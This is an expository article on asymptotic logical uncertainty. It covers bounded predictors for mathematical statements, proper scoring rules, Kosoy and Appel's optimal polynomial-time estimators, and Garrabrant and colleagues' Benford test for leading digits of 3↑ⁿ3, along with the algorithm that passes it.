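# Asymptotic logical uncertainty and polynomial-time optimal predictors

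## Uncertainty that comes from limited computing time

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements whose truth already follows from what a reasoner knows. For example, a reasoner may be unsure whether a large number is prime, what a distant digit of π is, or what a given program will print. It needs no further observations, only more time to work out the answer. Asymptotic logical uncertainty is the study of bounded predictors, algorithms that must output a probability for a mathematical statement within a stated time limit. Predictors are judged by how they behave on ever larger questions. The field uses probability theory and computational complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory and randomness problems require.

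Kosoy and Appel (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, introduce the problem with a bet. Two friends are walking through a city when a car passes with the licence plate 7614829. One offers to bet, at odds of 10 to 1, that the number is composite. He is not unusually good at mental arithmetic and has almost certainly never seen the car before, so his offer isn't based on hidden knowledge. The other friend cannot work out in her head whether the number is prime, but she can estimate the probability that it is.

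By the prime number theorem, roughly one number in ln N is prime in the neighbourhood of a large number N. Here ln N is about 15.85, which gives a starting figure of 6.3%. The plate is odd, and since practically all primes are odd, they are twice as dense among odd numbers as among numbers in general. Its digits add up to 37, so 3 does not divide it, and this raises the figure by a factor of 3/2. It does not end in 0 or 5, which adds a factor of 5/4:

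1/15.85 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 ≈ 0.237

So the probability that 7614829 is prime is about 24%. (Kosoy and Appel round the first factor to 0.06 and get 22%.) At 10 to 1, the bet is worth taking whenever the probability exceeds 1/11, or about 9%, so she takes it. She loses, because 7614829 = 271 × 28099.

Despite the loss, 24% was a reasonable estimate. If she had kept dividing, she would have found that none of 7, 11 and 13 divides the number, and the same rule of multiplication would have raised her estimate to 33%. After every prime up to 269, it would have been a little above 60%. The next prime, 271, divides the number, so the estimate would then have fallen to zero. Each estimate was reasonable for someone who had to stop at that point, even though extra work would have taken her further from the truth for a long stretch. The probability therefore depends on both the statement and the amount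 of calculation done.

### Missing information and missing computation

Ordinary probability theory cannot account for the 24%. On the frequentist view, a probability is a long-run frequency, but a single number is either prime or not, so there is nothing to count. On the Bayesian view, a probability is a degree of confidence, but the standard theory assumes that uncertainty comes only from lack of information. The plate contains all the information needed to answer the question, so the probability can again only be 0 or 1.

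This follows from the laws of probability. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. She must likewise be certain that 7614829 is composite, even if no one has found the factor 271.

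The same work distinguishes the two kinds of ignorance using the example of a computer whose program is known. An observer may be unable to predict the output because the input came from a coin toss she did not see. She cannot work out how the coin fell by thinking, so she has to look. Or she may know the input but be unable to predict the output because the program computes whether a particular digit of π is even or odd, and she has not had time to compute it herself. In that case she could work out the answer by thinking, given enough time. Most practical problems involve both kinds of ignorance.

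The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967 that a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π must, to obey the theory fully, compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published the same year, opens with Savage's remark and proposes binding the reasoner only to the implications she has established. In a 2004 paper, Haim Gaifman sketched a way to assign probabilities to arithmetical statements for a reasoner with limited deductive capacity. Relaxing the theory in such ways makes the 24% permissible, but explaining why 24% is better than 70% also requires a standard of good prediction.

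In considering which statements the standard should cover, Kosoy and Appel compare the claim about the plate with the claim that no odd perfect number exists (a perfect number equals the sum of its proper divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3). A direct test settles a bet on the first claim within a time that both parties can calculate beforehand. Nobody knows how long a bet on the second would stay open, or whether a proof exists. They think it is much less clear that a probability for the second claim means anything, and they build their theory on families of questions rather than the sentences of a formal logic.

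### Time limits, negligible errors and advice

Complexity theorists measure running time against the size n of the input, for instance its number of digits. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most a constant times some fixed power of n steps. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives multiplication as an example. The method taught in school multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n² steps. The running time of trial division grows much faster. At worst, it means trying primes up to about 3,000 for a seven-digit plate and up to 10⁵⁰ for a hundred-digit number.

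Computer scientists treat polynomial time as feasible partly because the boundary hardly depends on the details of the machine or on how the input is written down. A polynomial-time algorithm that calls a polynomial-time subroutine also still runs in polynomial time. Aaronson concedes that this convention counts an algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps as inefficient, though in practice it would be far faster than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Some growth rates also fall between polynomial and exponential. He defends the convention on empirical grounds, arguing that it has lasted because the algorithms people actually find have so often been either polynomial and usable or exponential and unusable.

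A polynomial-time test for primality has been known since 2002, so whether a number is prime is uncertain only to someone without the time to run the test. The fastest known methods for finding a number's prime factors take more than polynomial time, and a theory of polynomial-time prediction is useful for questions of this kind.

A function of a size parameter k is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than one over every polynomial in k. For example, 2⁻ᵏ is negligible and k⁻¹⁰⁰ is not, although 2⁻ᵏ drops below k⁻¹⁰⁰ for good only when k is close to 1,000. This definition of a small error suits polynomial time because a negligible quantity multiplied by any polynomial is still negligible. If each call to a subroutine fails with negligible probability, a polynomial-time algorithm can call it as often as its time allows and the total risk of failure remains negligible.

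Advice is a string given to an algorithm without counting the time needed to compute it. The string depends only on the size parameter, so every question of the same size comes with the same advice. For seven-digit plates, the advice might be a list of the primes below 3,163, which are the only divisors that trial division needs to test. Because long advice can store the results of long computations, theorists restrict its length, often to a constant or a fixed multiple of log k. An algorithm without advice is called uniform.

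Kosoy and Appel admit that algorithms with advice are not entirely realistic. They suggest reading them as algorithms that answer quickly after a slow precomputation, but note that this works only if some program could compute the advice. The definition does not guarantee this, since one bit of advice for each k could record whether the k-th computer program ever halts, which no algorithm can decide in general. More generally, if the answer to every question of size k depends only on k, one bit of advice is enough to answer all questions of that size. The amount of advice allowed also affects what it means to call a predictor the best of its kind, because allowing more advice increases both the number of predictors that could qualify and the number they must be compared with.

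### Scoring a prediction

Two standards for judging probabilities in weather forecasting and statistics also apply here. The first is calibration, which means that statements given probability p turn out true in a fraction p of cases. A forecaster whose 30% claims come true 80% of the time is badly calibrated.

The second is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth, with truth counted as 1 and falsehood as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose that 24 out of a hundred numbers that have passed the tests by 2, 3 and 5 are prime. A predictor that cannot tell the hundred numbers apart has to give them all the same probability. The table shows its Brier score and, for comparison, its average error without squaring.

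| Probability given to each number | Brier score | Average error without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 0.10 | 0.202 | 0.292 |
| 0.24 | 0.182 | 0.365 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.760 |

The Brier score is lowest at 0.24, the true proportion. The unsquared error is lowest at 0, so a predictor trained on it would learn to call every one of these numbers composite. The algebra is short. If a fraction p of the statements is true and the predictor answers q, its Brier score is

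p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right does not depend on q, and the second is zero exactly when q = p, so the average squared error is smallest when q = p. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Kosoy and Appel also want their theory to cover quantities with more than two possible values. Squared error suits these too, because its average is smallest at the expected value.

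Calibration alone is too weak a requirement. A predictor that gives 6.3% to every number of about the size of the plate is well calibrated, because about 6.3% of those numbers are prime, and its Brier score is 0.059. A second predictor first tests for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5, then gives 0 to the numbers that fail and 24% to those that pass. It is equally well calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.048. A full primality test scores 0. Unlike calibration, the Brier score reflects how much of the available structure a predictor has used.

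Limited computing time is closely linked to missing information. Kosoy and Appel begin with a model in which someone draws x at random and reveals only a summary of it, such as which of 2, 3 and 5 divide it. Of all predictors that use only the summary, the one with the smallest average squared error gives exactly the conditional probability, which is 0 or 24% in this example. They then let the predictor see all of x but limit its running time. An optimal estimator is, roughly, an efficient predictor whose Brier score no other efficient predictor beats by more than an asymptotically small amount.

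### Why the criteria concern the limit

The best predictor of whether seven-digit numbers are prime is trivial. It is a program containing a table of the correct answers for all nine million of them, which achieves a perfect score without doing any arithmetic. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes this sort of program as feeling like cheating, because its code already contains the results of the computation. The same method works for any finite list of questions, however hard, since a table of correct answers exists even if nobody knows how to write it.

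But a fixed program has a fixed length, so its table must be finite. On an infinite sequence of questions, it will eventually have to calculate or guess. Both main proposals therefore constrain predictors only in the limit. Kosoy and Appel assign a probability distribution over questions to each value of k and compare predictors as k grows. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, fix an infinite sequence of sentences about the leading digits of enormous powers of 3 and require the predictor's probabilities to converge to the right value, about 0.301. Critics may fairly object that neither criterion constrains a predictor's answer to any single question, such as the one about 7614829.

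An asymptotic test does not rule out every hard-coded solution. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that a program can pass their test with the number 0.301 written into its code. A single frequency fits in a program of fixed length, but a table of answers has to grow with the number of questions.

Much of the earlier work in this field used limits differently from the way described above. It let an algorithm revise its guess about a single sentence forever and defined the sentence's probability as the limit of those guesses. For example, a program can print 0.5 while it searches for a proof or a refutation, then switch to 1 or 0 when it finds one. Its guesses converge to the truth for every sentence that the axioms decide, so, as Garrabrant and colleagues observe, the whole difficulty lies in sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. However, the limit is in general uncomputable,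 and someone who must bet today learns nothing from it. *Non-axiomatic math reasoning with naive Bayes*, an online essay, describes such a scheme for statements about the integers. Its probabilities approach the truth, but no computable function can estimate how long that will take.

A bounded predictor must assign a probability to each sentence within a number of steps fixed by the sentence's size or position in a list. The size of the questions tends to infinity, but the time for each one is finite and known beforehand. Kosoy and Appel require the time limit to be polynomial, while Garrabrant and colleagues also allow limits that grow far faster.

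The algorithm in *Logical Induction* combines features of both approaches. It revises its probabilities day by day, and they become logically consistent only in the limit. That guarantee alone would be weak, because a reasoner could meet it while giving 100% probability to each of two incompatible claims about a program's output until the program finished running. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that their algorithm learns many patterns well before it could verify the individual cases. They concede that it uses resources inefficiently and that their bounds on its convergence speed are poor.

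## The Benford test for leading digits

Garrabrant and colleagues test bounded predictors on the first digits of a sequence of powers of 3 that soon become too large for any computer to write out. They build the sequence with up-arrow notation. One arrow stands for an ordinary power, so 3↑k is 3ᵏ. Two arrows repeat that operation, so 3↑↑k is a tower of k threes. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, and so on. With n for the number of arrows, the rules are:

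3↑¹k = 3ᵏ, 3↑ⁿ1 = 3, 3↑ⁿk = 3↑ⁿ⁻¹(3↑ⁿ(k − 1))

The sequence in the test is 3↑ⁿ3 for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It begins:

- 3↑3 = 3³ = 27
- 3↑↑3 = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑7,625,597,484,987, a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes

A tower of four threes has about 3.6 trillion digits, but its first digit is easy to find with logarithms. Multiplying the exponent 7,625,597,484,987 by log₁₀3 gives 3,638,334,640,024.0997, and 10 to the power 0.0997 is about 1.26, so the number begins with a 1. For five threes, the same method needs log₁₀3 to more than 3.6 trillion decimal places. For six, the number of decimal places needed has trillions of digits. Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know the first digit of 3↑↑↑3.

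Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be a list of all sentences of first-order logic over ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let sₙ be the position in this list of the sentence "The first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1". A bounded predictor M takes a number N and outputs M(N), the probability it assigns to φ_N. M passes the Benford test if M(sₙ) converges to log₁₀2, about 0.30103, as n grows.

The predictor must finish within a constant multiple of R(N) = T(N)·N⁴·log T(N) steps, where T is any increasing function between N and 3↑ᵏN for some fixed k. The extra factor N⁴·log T(N) gives a predictor time to simulate many other programs. With a large k, a predictor might have time to compute the first few numbers in the sequence, but k stays fixed while n grows, so 3↑ⁿ3 eventually exceeds every such limit.

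### Benford's law for the powers of 3

The figure 0.301 comes from Benford's law, which gives the frequency of the first digit d as log₁₀(1 + 1/d). Under the law, about 30.1% of numbers begin with 1, 17.6% with 2 and 4.6% with 9. The law is a theorem for the powers of 3. The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed the pattern in tables of logarithms in 1881, and the physicist Frank Benford later found it in twenty collections of data, from the areas of rivers to street addresses.

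A power 3ᵐ begins with 1 exactly when it lies between 10ʲ and 2 × 10ʲ for some whole number j. Taking logarithms turns this into

j ≤ m·log₁₀3 < j + log₁₀2

The number 3ᵐ begins with a 1 when the fractional part of m·log₁₀3 is less than log₁₀2, which is about 0.30103. For example, 9 × log₁₀3 is about 4.294, and 3⁹ = 19,683 begins with a 1. Benford's law follows if the fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1, because the share that falls in any subinterval then tends to the length of that subinterval.

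The fractional parts of the multiples of log₁₀3 spread evenly because log₁₀3 is irrational. If it were a fraction a/b, then 3ᵇ would equal 10ᵃ, which is impossible because 3ᵇ is odd and 10ᵃ is even. Berger and Hill, in *A Short Introduction to the Mathematical Theory of Benford's Law*, derive the even spread from Hermann Weyl's theorem that the fractional parts of θ, 2θ, 3θ and so on are evenly spread for any irrational θ.

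The proof wraps the interval into a circle by mapping the fractional part of mθ to the complex number e^(2πimθ). By Weyl's criterion, the points spread evenly if, for every nonzero integer t, the average of e^(2πitmθ) over m = 1, …, N tends to 0 as N grows. The terms form a geometric series whose sum has absolute value at most 2/|e^(2πitθ) − 1| for every N. The denominator is nonzero because θ is irrational. Since the sum is bounded, dividing it by N gives an average that tends to 0.

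The first twenty powers of 3 begin with the digits 3, 9, 2, 8, 2, 7, 2, 6, 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 4, 1, 4, 1, 3, 1, 3. Six of these digits are 1s, and Benford's law predicts 6.02. Of the first fifty powers, thirteen begin with 1, while the law predicts about fifteen.

These digits have the right frequency but are far from random. If one power begins with a 1, the next must begin with 3, 4 or 5. *Complexity of Leading Digit Sequences* (He, Hildebrand and colleagues, 2018) proves that only 6n + 3 different blocks of n consecutive first digits occur. For blocks of ten digits, that is 63 out of about 3.5 billion conceivable ones. A predictor that gave every power of 3 a probability of 0.301 of beginning with 1 would be well calibrated, but it would ignore a pattern that anyone with a table of logarithms can use. The answer 0.301 is good only where a bounded predictor cannot find a better one.

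### Why the proof does not reach 3↑ⁿ3

Weyl's theorem gives the frequency of each leading digit among all powers of 3. The numbers 3↑ⁿ3 are a vanishingly sparse subset of these powers, and in such a subset a leading digit can have any frequency. For example, infinitely many powers of 3 begin with 1, so some sequence of them grows as fast as 3↑ⁿ3 and contains only numbers that begin with 1.

Mathematicians know little about the first digits of particular sequences that grow this fast. *A local Benford Law for a class of arithmetic sequences* (Cai, Hildebrand and Li, 2018) lists even 2^(2ⁿ) as an open problem, although it grows far more slowly than 3↑ⁿ3. The existing results cover typical cases. Berger and Hill show that repeatedly squaring a positive number gives a sequence that obeys Benford's law for almost every starting number, meaning that a starting number drawn at random from a continuous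 distribution works with probability 1. There are still uncountably many exceptions. The same holds for repeatedly replacing x by eˣ, which produces towers of powers.

Berger and Hill's *Benford's Law Strikes Back* gives an extreme exception, using the rule that replaces x with x² + 1. Starting from a certain number close to 9.9496230, the rule produces only numbers that begin with 9. Nobody has proved whether the sequence starting from 0 obeys the law. A theorem about almost every starting point does not settle whether a particular sequence, such as 3↑ⁿ3, obeys the law.

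Counting can't confirm the frequencies either, because the first two numbers begin with 2 and 7, and the leading digit of the third is already infeasible to compute. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that their test assumes Benford frequencies for 3↑ⁿ3. They think the assumption is likely to be true but not very important, since any sufficiently fast-growing sequence that obeys the law could be used instead. This reply addresses the frequencies, but the test also needs a sequence without usable patterns, as the consecutive powers of 3 show.

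### Certain of the last digit

The last digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is always 7. The last digits of the powers of 3 repeat in the cycle 3, 9, 7, 1, so the last digit of 3ᵐ depends only on the remainder when m is divided by 4. Each 3↑ⁿ3 equals 3ᵐ, where m is itself an odd power of 3 (3 when n = 1, 27 when n = 2, and a very tall tower of 3s when n = 3). Every odd power of 3 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, so the last digit is the third in the cycle, which is 7.

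A good predictor should therefore assign a probability approaching 1 to the claim that 3↑ⁿ3 ends in 7, but only 0.301 to the claim that it begins with 1. Both claims concern the same number, which is too large for the predictor to write down. How uncertain a predictor should be thus depends on whether the particular question has a shortcut, not on the size of the number.

### Irreducible patterns

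Garrabrant and colleagues make the absence of short cuts precise with the notion of an irreducible pattern. They start with an infinite set S of sentence numbers. ZFC must prove or disprove every sentence in the set, and some program must recognise within T(N) steps whether N belongs to it. They then consider every program W that could serve as a selection rule, picking out those members of S that it accepts within the same time limit. The set S is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c such that, for every W and every m from 3 upwards for which W selects at least m sentences,

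|r(m,W) − p| < c·k(W)·√(log log m) / √m

Here r(m,W) is the fraction of provable sentences among the first m that W selects, and k(W) is the length of W in bits. The formula requires r(m,W) to approach p as m grows, for any quick method of selecting sentences. The constant c allows for irregularities at the start.

The formula includes the length k(W) so that a program can't exceed the permitted deviation just by memorizing which sentences are true. A program could list the first thousand true sentences in S and select exactly those, but it would have to be long, and the formula allows longer programs a larger deviation. If c·k(W) is 2, the permitted deviation is about 0.25 after 100 selections, 0.03 after 10,000 and 0.003 after a million.

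The rate at which the bound shrinks comes from the law of the iterated logarithm. After m tosses of a coin with bias p, the fraction of heads typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/m). But larger deviations keep recurring in an infinite run of tosses, and by this law the largest of them are about √(2p(1 − p)·log log m / m). If the definition required a bound that shrank any faster than √(log log m)/√m, it would exclude genuine coins.

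Without the selection rules, the bound would be too easy to satisfy. *Leading Digits of Mersenne Numbers* (2017) compares the first digits of a billion terms of 2^(n²) with the predictions of Benford's law and finds deviations on the order of 10,000. In a billion tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.301, the number of heads would typically differ from the expected count by about 14,500, so the totals look like those of a coin. Cai and colleagues prove that the first digits of pairs of neighbouring terms also behave like independent draws. Triples do not, because each term is four times the square of the previous term, divided by the term before that, and a selection rule can exploit this relation.

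### What a true coin would do

Garrabrant and colleagues check their definition against real randomness. They prove that if independent flips of a coin with bias p decided, for each N in S, whether the sentence counts as provable, then S would almost surely be an irreducible pattern with probability p.

For a single rule W, this follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. W selects sentences without using the results of the tosses, so the tosses it selects are as random as the rest. The difficulty is that the same constant c must work for infinitely many programs.

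The proof bounds the largest deviation that ever occurs for W, measured in units of √(log log m)/√m. For any small ε, there is a level that this deviation exceeds with probability at most ε. To reach slightly more than twice that level, a run of tosses must first exceed the level and then deviate by the same amount again in fresh tosses, which has probability at most ε². Repeating this doubling ℓ times gives a probability of at most ε^(2^ℓ) for a deviation about 2^ℓ times as large.

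There are at most 4^(2^ℓ) programs with lengths from 2^ℓ bits up to 2^(ℓ+1). Longer programs are allowed larger deviations, so each of these programs breaks the bound with probability at most ε^(2^ℓ). The probability that any program of any length breaks it is therefore at most the sum of (4ε)^(2^ℓ) over ℓ = 0, 1, 2 and so on. This sum tends to 0 as ε does, so with probability 1 some constant c is large enough for every program.

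The theorem shows that the definition does not exclude random sequences. It is still a conjecture that the sentences about 3↑ⁿ3 form an irreducible pattern. Proving it would also prove Benford's law for the first digit 1 in this sequence, because one of the selection rules is the program that accepts everything.

The definition may admit some sequences that a stricter notion of randomness would reject. This does not weaken the test, because admitting more sequences only makes it harder to pass. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, the online post where the definition first appeared, treats it as a necessary condition for a sequence to look like coin flips. The theory of algorithmic randomness offers other definitions, but it generally allows every computable test and focuses on fair coins. Garrabrant and colleagues believe that any reasonable definition from that theory would imply theirs.

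### The generalised test

A predictor with the same time limit as before passes the generalised Benford test if, for every irreducible pattern S with probability p, its probabilities M(N) converge to p as N runs through S. If the sentences about 3↑ⁿ3 are an irreducible pattern with probability log₁₀2, every predictor that passes the generalised test also passes the original one. Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that passes the generalised test.

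The generalised test also covers the last digit of 3↑ⁿ3, which is always 7. A recognisable sequence of provable sentences is an irreducible pattern with probability 1, because no selection rule can pick out a false one. A predictor that passes the test must therefore assign "3↑ⁿ3 ends in 7" a probability that approaches 1 as n grows.

A sentence can belong to several patterns, which raises the problem of choosing a reference class. If 30% of the sentences in one pattern were true and 60% in another, it would be unclear which figure to use for a sentence in both. This conflict cannot persist for irreducible patterns, because any two that share infinitely many sentences must have the same frequency of truth. The program that recognises the second pattern is also a selection rule for the first, so the shared sentences must be true with the first pattern's frequency. By the same argument, they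 must also be true with the second's.

The test sets no requirement for sentences outside every irreducible pattern, such as those that ZFC neither proves nor refutes. A later post, *Benford Test with Gaps*, proposes a variant for patterns that mix undecidable sentences with decidable ones. Its author knew of no algorithm that satisfies the variant and proved that a similar but stronger property is impossible.

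### Objections

Some object that a program can pass the original test just by storing the number 0.301. Garrabrant and colleagues reply that the hard part is to pass in a natural way. "Natural" has no exact meaning here, and the generalised test answers the objection better. A program can store the answers for the first digit, the last digit and a thousand other patterns, but to pass the generalised test it must also converge on every irreducible pattern that its author never thought of. A sensible learning method can fail even the original test. Another post in the series, also titled *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, describes an attempt modelled on Solomonoff induction, a general prediction method that favours short programs, and reports that it fails.

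The first version of the test, in the post *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty The Benford Test*, had a different problem because it used the Ackermann numbers n↑ⁿn instead of 3↑ⁿ3. When n is a power of 10, so is n↑ⁿn, and its first digit is 1. The correct probability was therefore 1 for n = 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and 0.301 for every other n. In terms of irreducible patterns, a very short rule selects the powers of 10, for which every sentence is true, so the sequence has to be split into two patterns. Switching to 3↑ⁿ3 removed the exception and made the correct probability the same for every n. According to the post that made the change, the new version is no weaker as a test, and the algorithm presented later in the series also passes the old one.

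The exception also shows that such a sequence can easily contain a hidden pattern, and readers of the first post raised similar doubts. One pointed out that n↑ⁿn is even whenever n is even, and asked whether the test was a reasonable requirement at every level of computing power. The author answered that parity concerns the last digit and matters little for the first. He told readers who doubted that the first digits were patternless that he believed they were, but that they could substitute any other sequence they considered pseudorandom.

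With the substitution, the general idea no longer depends on the conjecture about 3↑ⁿ3, but the original test still does. If 3↑ⁿ3 turned out to begin with 1 for 40% of even n and 20% of odd n, with no further pattern, a good predictor would learn to answer 0.4 for even n and 0.2 for odd n. It would fail the Benford test but could still pass the generalised one.

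## Algorithms that pass the Benford test

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm for the generalised Benford test estimates the probability of a sentence from the share of similar sentences that are true. The hard part is choosing the reference class, because a sentence belongs to many. For example, "3↑↑↑3 begins with a 1" is about first digits, is about powers of 3, and has fewer than fifty symbols.

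To assign a probability to the Nth sentence, the algorithm tries every candidate P among 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. It tests the candidates with all programs shorter than log N bits that accept N within T(N) steps. Each program stands for a class of sentences to which the Nth belongs. One program, X, proposes a reference class. Another, Y, challenges it with a subclass, made up of the sentences that both programs accept. The algorithm goes through these shared sentences in order, searches up to T(N) steps for a proof or disproof of each, and stops at the first one it cannot settle. If it settles Q sentences and a fraction F of them are true, the score of P is

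B_N(X, Y, P) = max{ K(X), |F − P|·√Q / (K(Y)·√(log log Q)) }

where K(X) and K(Y) are the lengths of the programs in bits. Low scores are good. The second term measures the gap between P and the observed frequency in the same units as the definition of an irreducible pattern. As in that definition, length counts against a program. A long X raises the score directly, and a long Y carries less weight as a challenger.

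For each P and each Y, the algorithm finds the X with the lowest score. It then takes the highest of these scores over all Y and outputs the P for which this highest score is lowest. A candidate P therefore does well if, for every Y, some short program X selects a class whose overlap with Y has a frequency of truth close to P.

### An example with two classes

Suppose that only two programs accept N. Program G has 2 bits and accepts a broad class, in which the algorithm has settled a million sentences and found half of them true. Program H has 3 bits and accepts a subclass of G's sentences, in which the algorithm has settled 10,000 and found 30% true. (Real programs are much longer.) Whenever H plays either role, the shared sentences are those of H. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

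| Candidate P | Best score when Y = G | Best score when Y = H | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 (X = G) | 4.47 (either X) | 4.47 |
| 0.4 | 3.36 (X = H) | 2.24 (X = G) | 3.36 |
| 0.3 | 3 (X = H) | 2 (X = G) | 3 |

The candidate 0.5 fits the broad class but fails when H is the challenger, because either choice of X then leaves the sentences of H. The candidate 0.3 conflicts with the million sentences of G, but it does better because H can serve as its reference class with a penalty of only 3.

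Every candidate between 0.211 and 0.389 scores 3. The algorithm tries candidates in increasing order and keeps the first of those that tie, so it would output 0.211. More evidence narrows the range, so with a million settled sentences in H and a hundred million in G, the output would be 0.290. With only 1,000 in H and a million in G, the evidence from H would be too weak to count against 0.5, and the output would be 0.494.

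### Running time and proof

There are N + 1 candidates, fewer than N programs for each of the two roles, and up to N sentences to check for each pair of programs, so there are about N⁴ rounds. Each round simulates programs for at most T(N) steps, and the simulation multiplies this time by about log T(N). The total running time is T(N)·N⁴·log T(N), up to a constant factor, which is the test's time limit.

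To prove that the algorithm passes, Garrabrant and colleagues suppose that N belongs to an irreducible pattern with probability p, and that the program Z recognises the pattern. They first show that a candidate close to p has a bounded score. The algorithm can choose X = Z for any Y, and the definition of an irreducible pattern, with its constant c, limits how far the frequency of truth among the sentences that Y selects can differ from p. The score therefore stays below C = K(Z) + c, however large N is.

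The proof then shows that a candidate P with a fixed error ε eventually scores more than C. This time Z is the challenger. Any X of at least C bits scores C or more because of its length, so only finitely many programs could give P a lower score. Each of these programs selects part of the pattern, where the frequency of truth tends to p. The gap between F and P therefore stays close to ε, while √Q/√(log log Q) grows without limit as the algorithm settles more sentences. For large enough N, no X keeps the score below C, so the algorithm rejects P.

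### A shortage of settled examples

The proof requires Q to grow without limit but not at any particular speed. For the sentences about 3↑ⁿ3, Q grows extremely slowly. Suppose the only way to settle the mth sentence is to compute 3↑ᵐ3. (Using logarithms removes only a level or two from a tower of powers.) The time limit T(N) is at most 3↑ᵏN for some fixed k, which is enough for the first k sentences. The next number is 3↑ᵏ⁺¹3 = 3↑ᵏ(3↑ᵏ3), so the algorithm cannot compute it until N reaches 3↑ᵏ3. In general, settling the mth sentence for m > k requires N to be at least 3↑ᵐ⁻¹3.

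The number of settled examples is therefore at most max(k, m + 1), where m is the number of terms of the sequence 27, 7,625,597,484,987, 3↑↑↑3, … that do not exceed N. The number of settled examples grows about as slowly as the inverse Ackermann function. With k = 3, the algorithm has three settled examples for every N below 3↑↑↑3. Every sentence with fewer symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe appears in the list before position 3↑↑↑3.

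Three examples are far too few for the guarantee. If Z has 100 bits, the argument above ensures an error below 0.1 only after the algorithm has settled at least 32 billion sentences of the pattern, so the theorem does not constrain the answer to any Benford sentence that anyone could write down. The algorithm might still answer about 0.3 for some of them, because the powers of 3 in general provide many settled examples with that frequency, but the theorem does not ensure that it would choose that class.

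The shortage is due to the test sequence, and other patterns supply far more data. If settling the nth sentence takes n³ steps and T(N) is N², then at sentence N the algorithm can settle every sentence of the pattern up to about number N^(2/3). At sentence one billion, for example, it can use every sentence of the pattern among the first million.

### Why selecting whole programs fails

The earlier attempt in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, modelled on Solomonoff induction, selects programs by their record on all questions together. The predictor slowly computes correct answers to the early questions. To answer a new question, it draws programs at random, favouring short ones, until it finds one that quickly reproduces all the correct answers computed so far, and then gives that program's answer. The programs may use randomness, so repeated draws can give different answers.

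The author had expected this method to pass. Any program that did badly on the Benford sentences could be replaced by a slightly longer one that tossed a coin with bias 0.301 for those sentences. The longer program would be more likely to get them right, and with enough sentences this advantage would outweigh its extra length.

The method fails because some sentences link the answers to others. One example is "the nth Benford sentence is true if and only if the A(n)th is", where A(n) is an Ackermann number and therefore much larger than n. If both truth values behave like coin tosses, the linking sentence is true with probability 0.301² + 0.699² ≈ 0.579. Suppose that a program has answered yes to it. By the time the program must answer the A(n)th Benford sentence, it can compute whether the nth is true. If it is, the program must answer yes again to be consistent. Being consistent does not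 hurt its chances of surviving, because if its earlier answer was wrong, the selection will eventually reject it anyway. The share of surviving programs that answer yes is therefore about 0.579, when it should be 0.301. If the nth sentence is false, the share is about 0.421.

In the comments, a reader found a flaw in the first version of this example, and the author repaired it by restricting the questions to linking sentences and the later Benford sentences. He had no formal proof of the failure, but he conjectured that every method that samples programs by their complexity and number of correct answers fails in the same way. The 2015 algorithm avoids the problem because it compares a probability with frequencies in classes of sentences, so programs' earlier answers don't affect the result.

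### Patterns with undecidable sentences

The 2015 algorithm stops counting at the first sentence it cannot settle, even if it could settle many later ones. Without this rule, its sample could be biased. For example, if proofs of the true sentences in a class tended to be shorter than disproofs of the false ones, the sentences settled so far would include too many true ones. But the rule also means that a single undecidable sentence near the start of a class stops the count there forever.

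*Benford Test with Gaps* therefore considers patterns in which each sentence appears to be provable, disprovable or undecidable at random. If each outcome has probability 1/3, the proposed test requires the predictor's probabilities to approach the interval from 1/3 to 2/3, whose ends correspond to counting all undecidable sentences as false or all as true. A stronger test would require the probabilities to converge to 1/2, the fraction of decidable sentences that are true.

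No predictor M can pass the stronger test. The proof replaces the nth undecidable sentence with "either this sentence is true, or M outputs a probability below 3/5 at least n times". If M goes below 3/5 only finitely often, all but finitely many of the new sentences are still undecidable. M must then converge to 1/2, which would take it below 3/5 infinitely often. If M instead goes below 3/5 infinitely often, every new sentence is provable, so two thirds of the pattern is true and one third is false. M must then converge to 2/3, so it can go below 3/5 only finitely often. Both cases end in contradiction. Under the weaker test, a predictor that always answered 2/3 would avoid this contradiction.

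### Two open questions

A predictor in the 2015 framework assigns each sentence a single probability, so it cannot revise its answer for a sentence ψ given more time. Garrabrant and colleagues work around this by running the predictor on ψ, not-not-ψ, not-not-not-not-ψ and so on. These sentences are equivalent, but each comes later in the list, where the predictor has more time. They say the predictor converges to p on ψ if its answers to these sentences converge to p. Their algorithm converges to 1 on every provable sentence and to 0 on every disprovable one. They do not know whether it converges on sentences that are neither.

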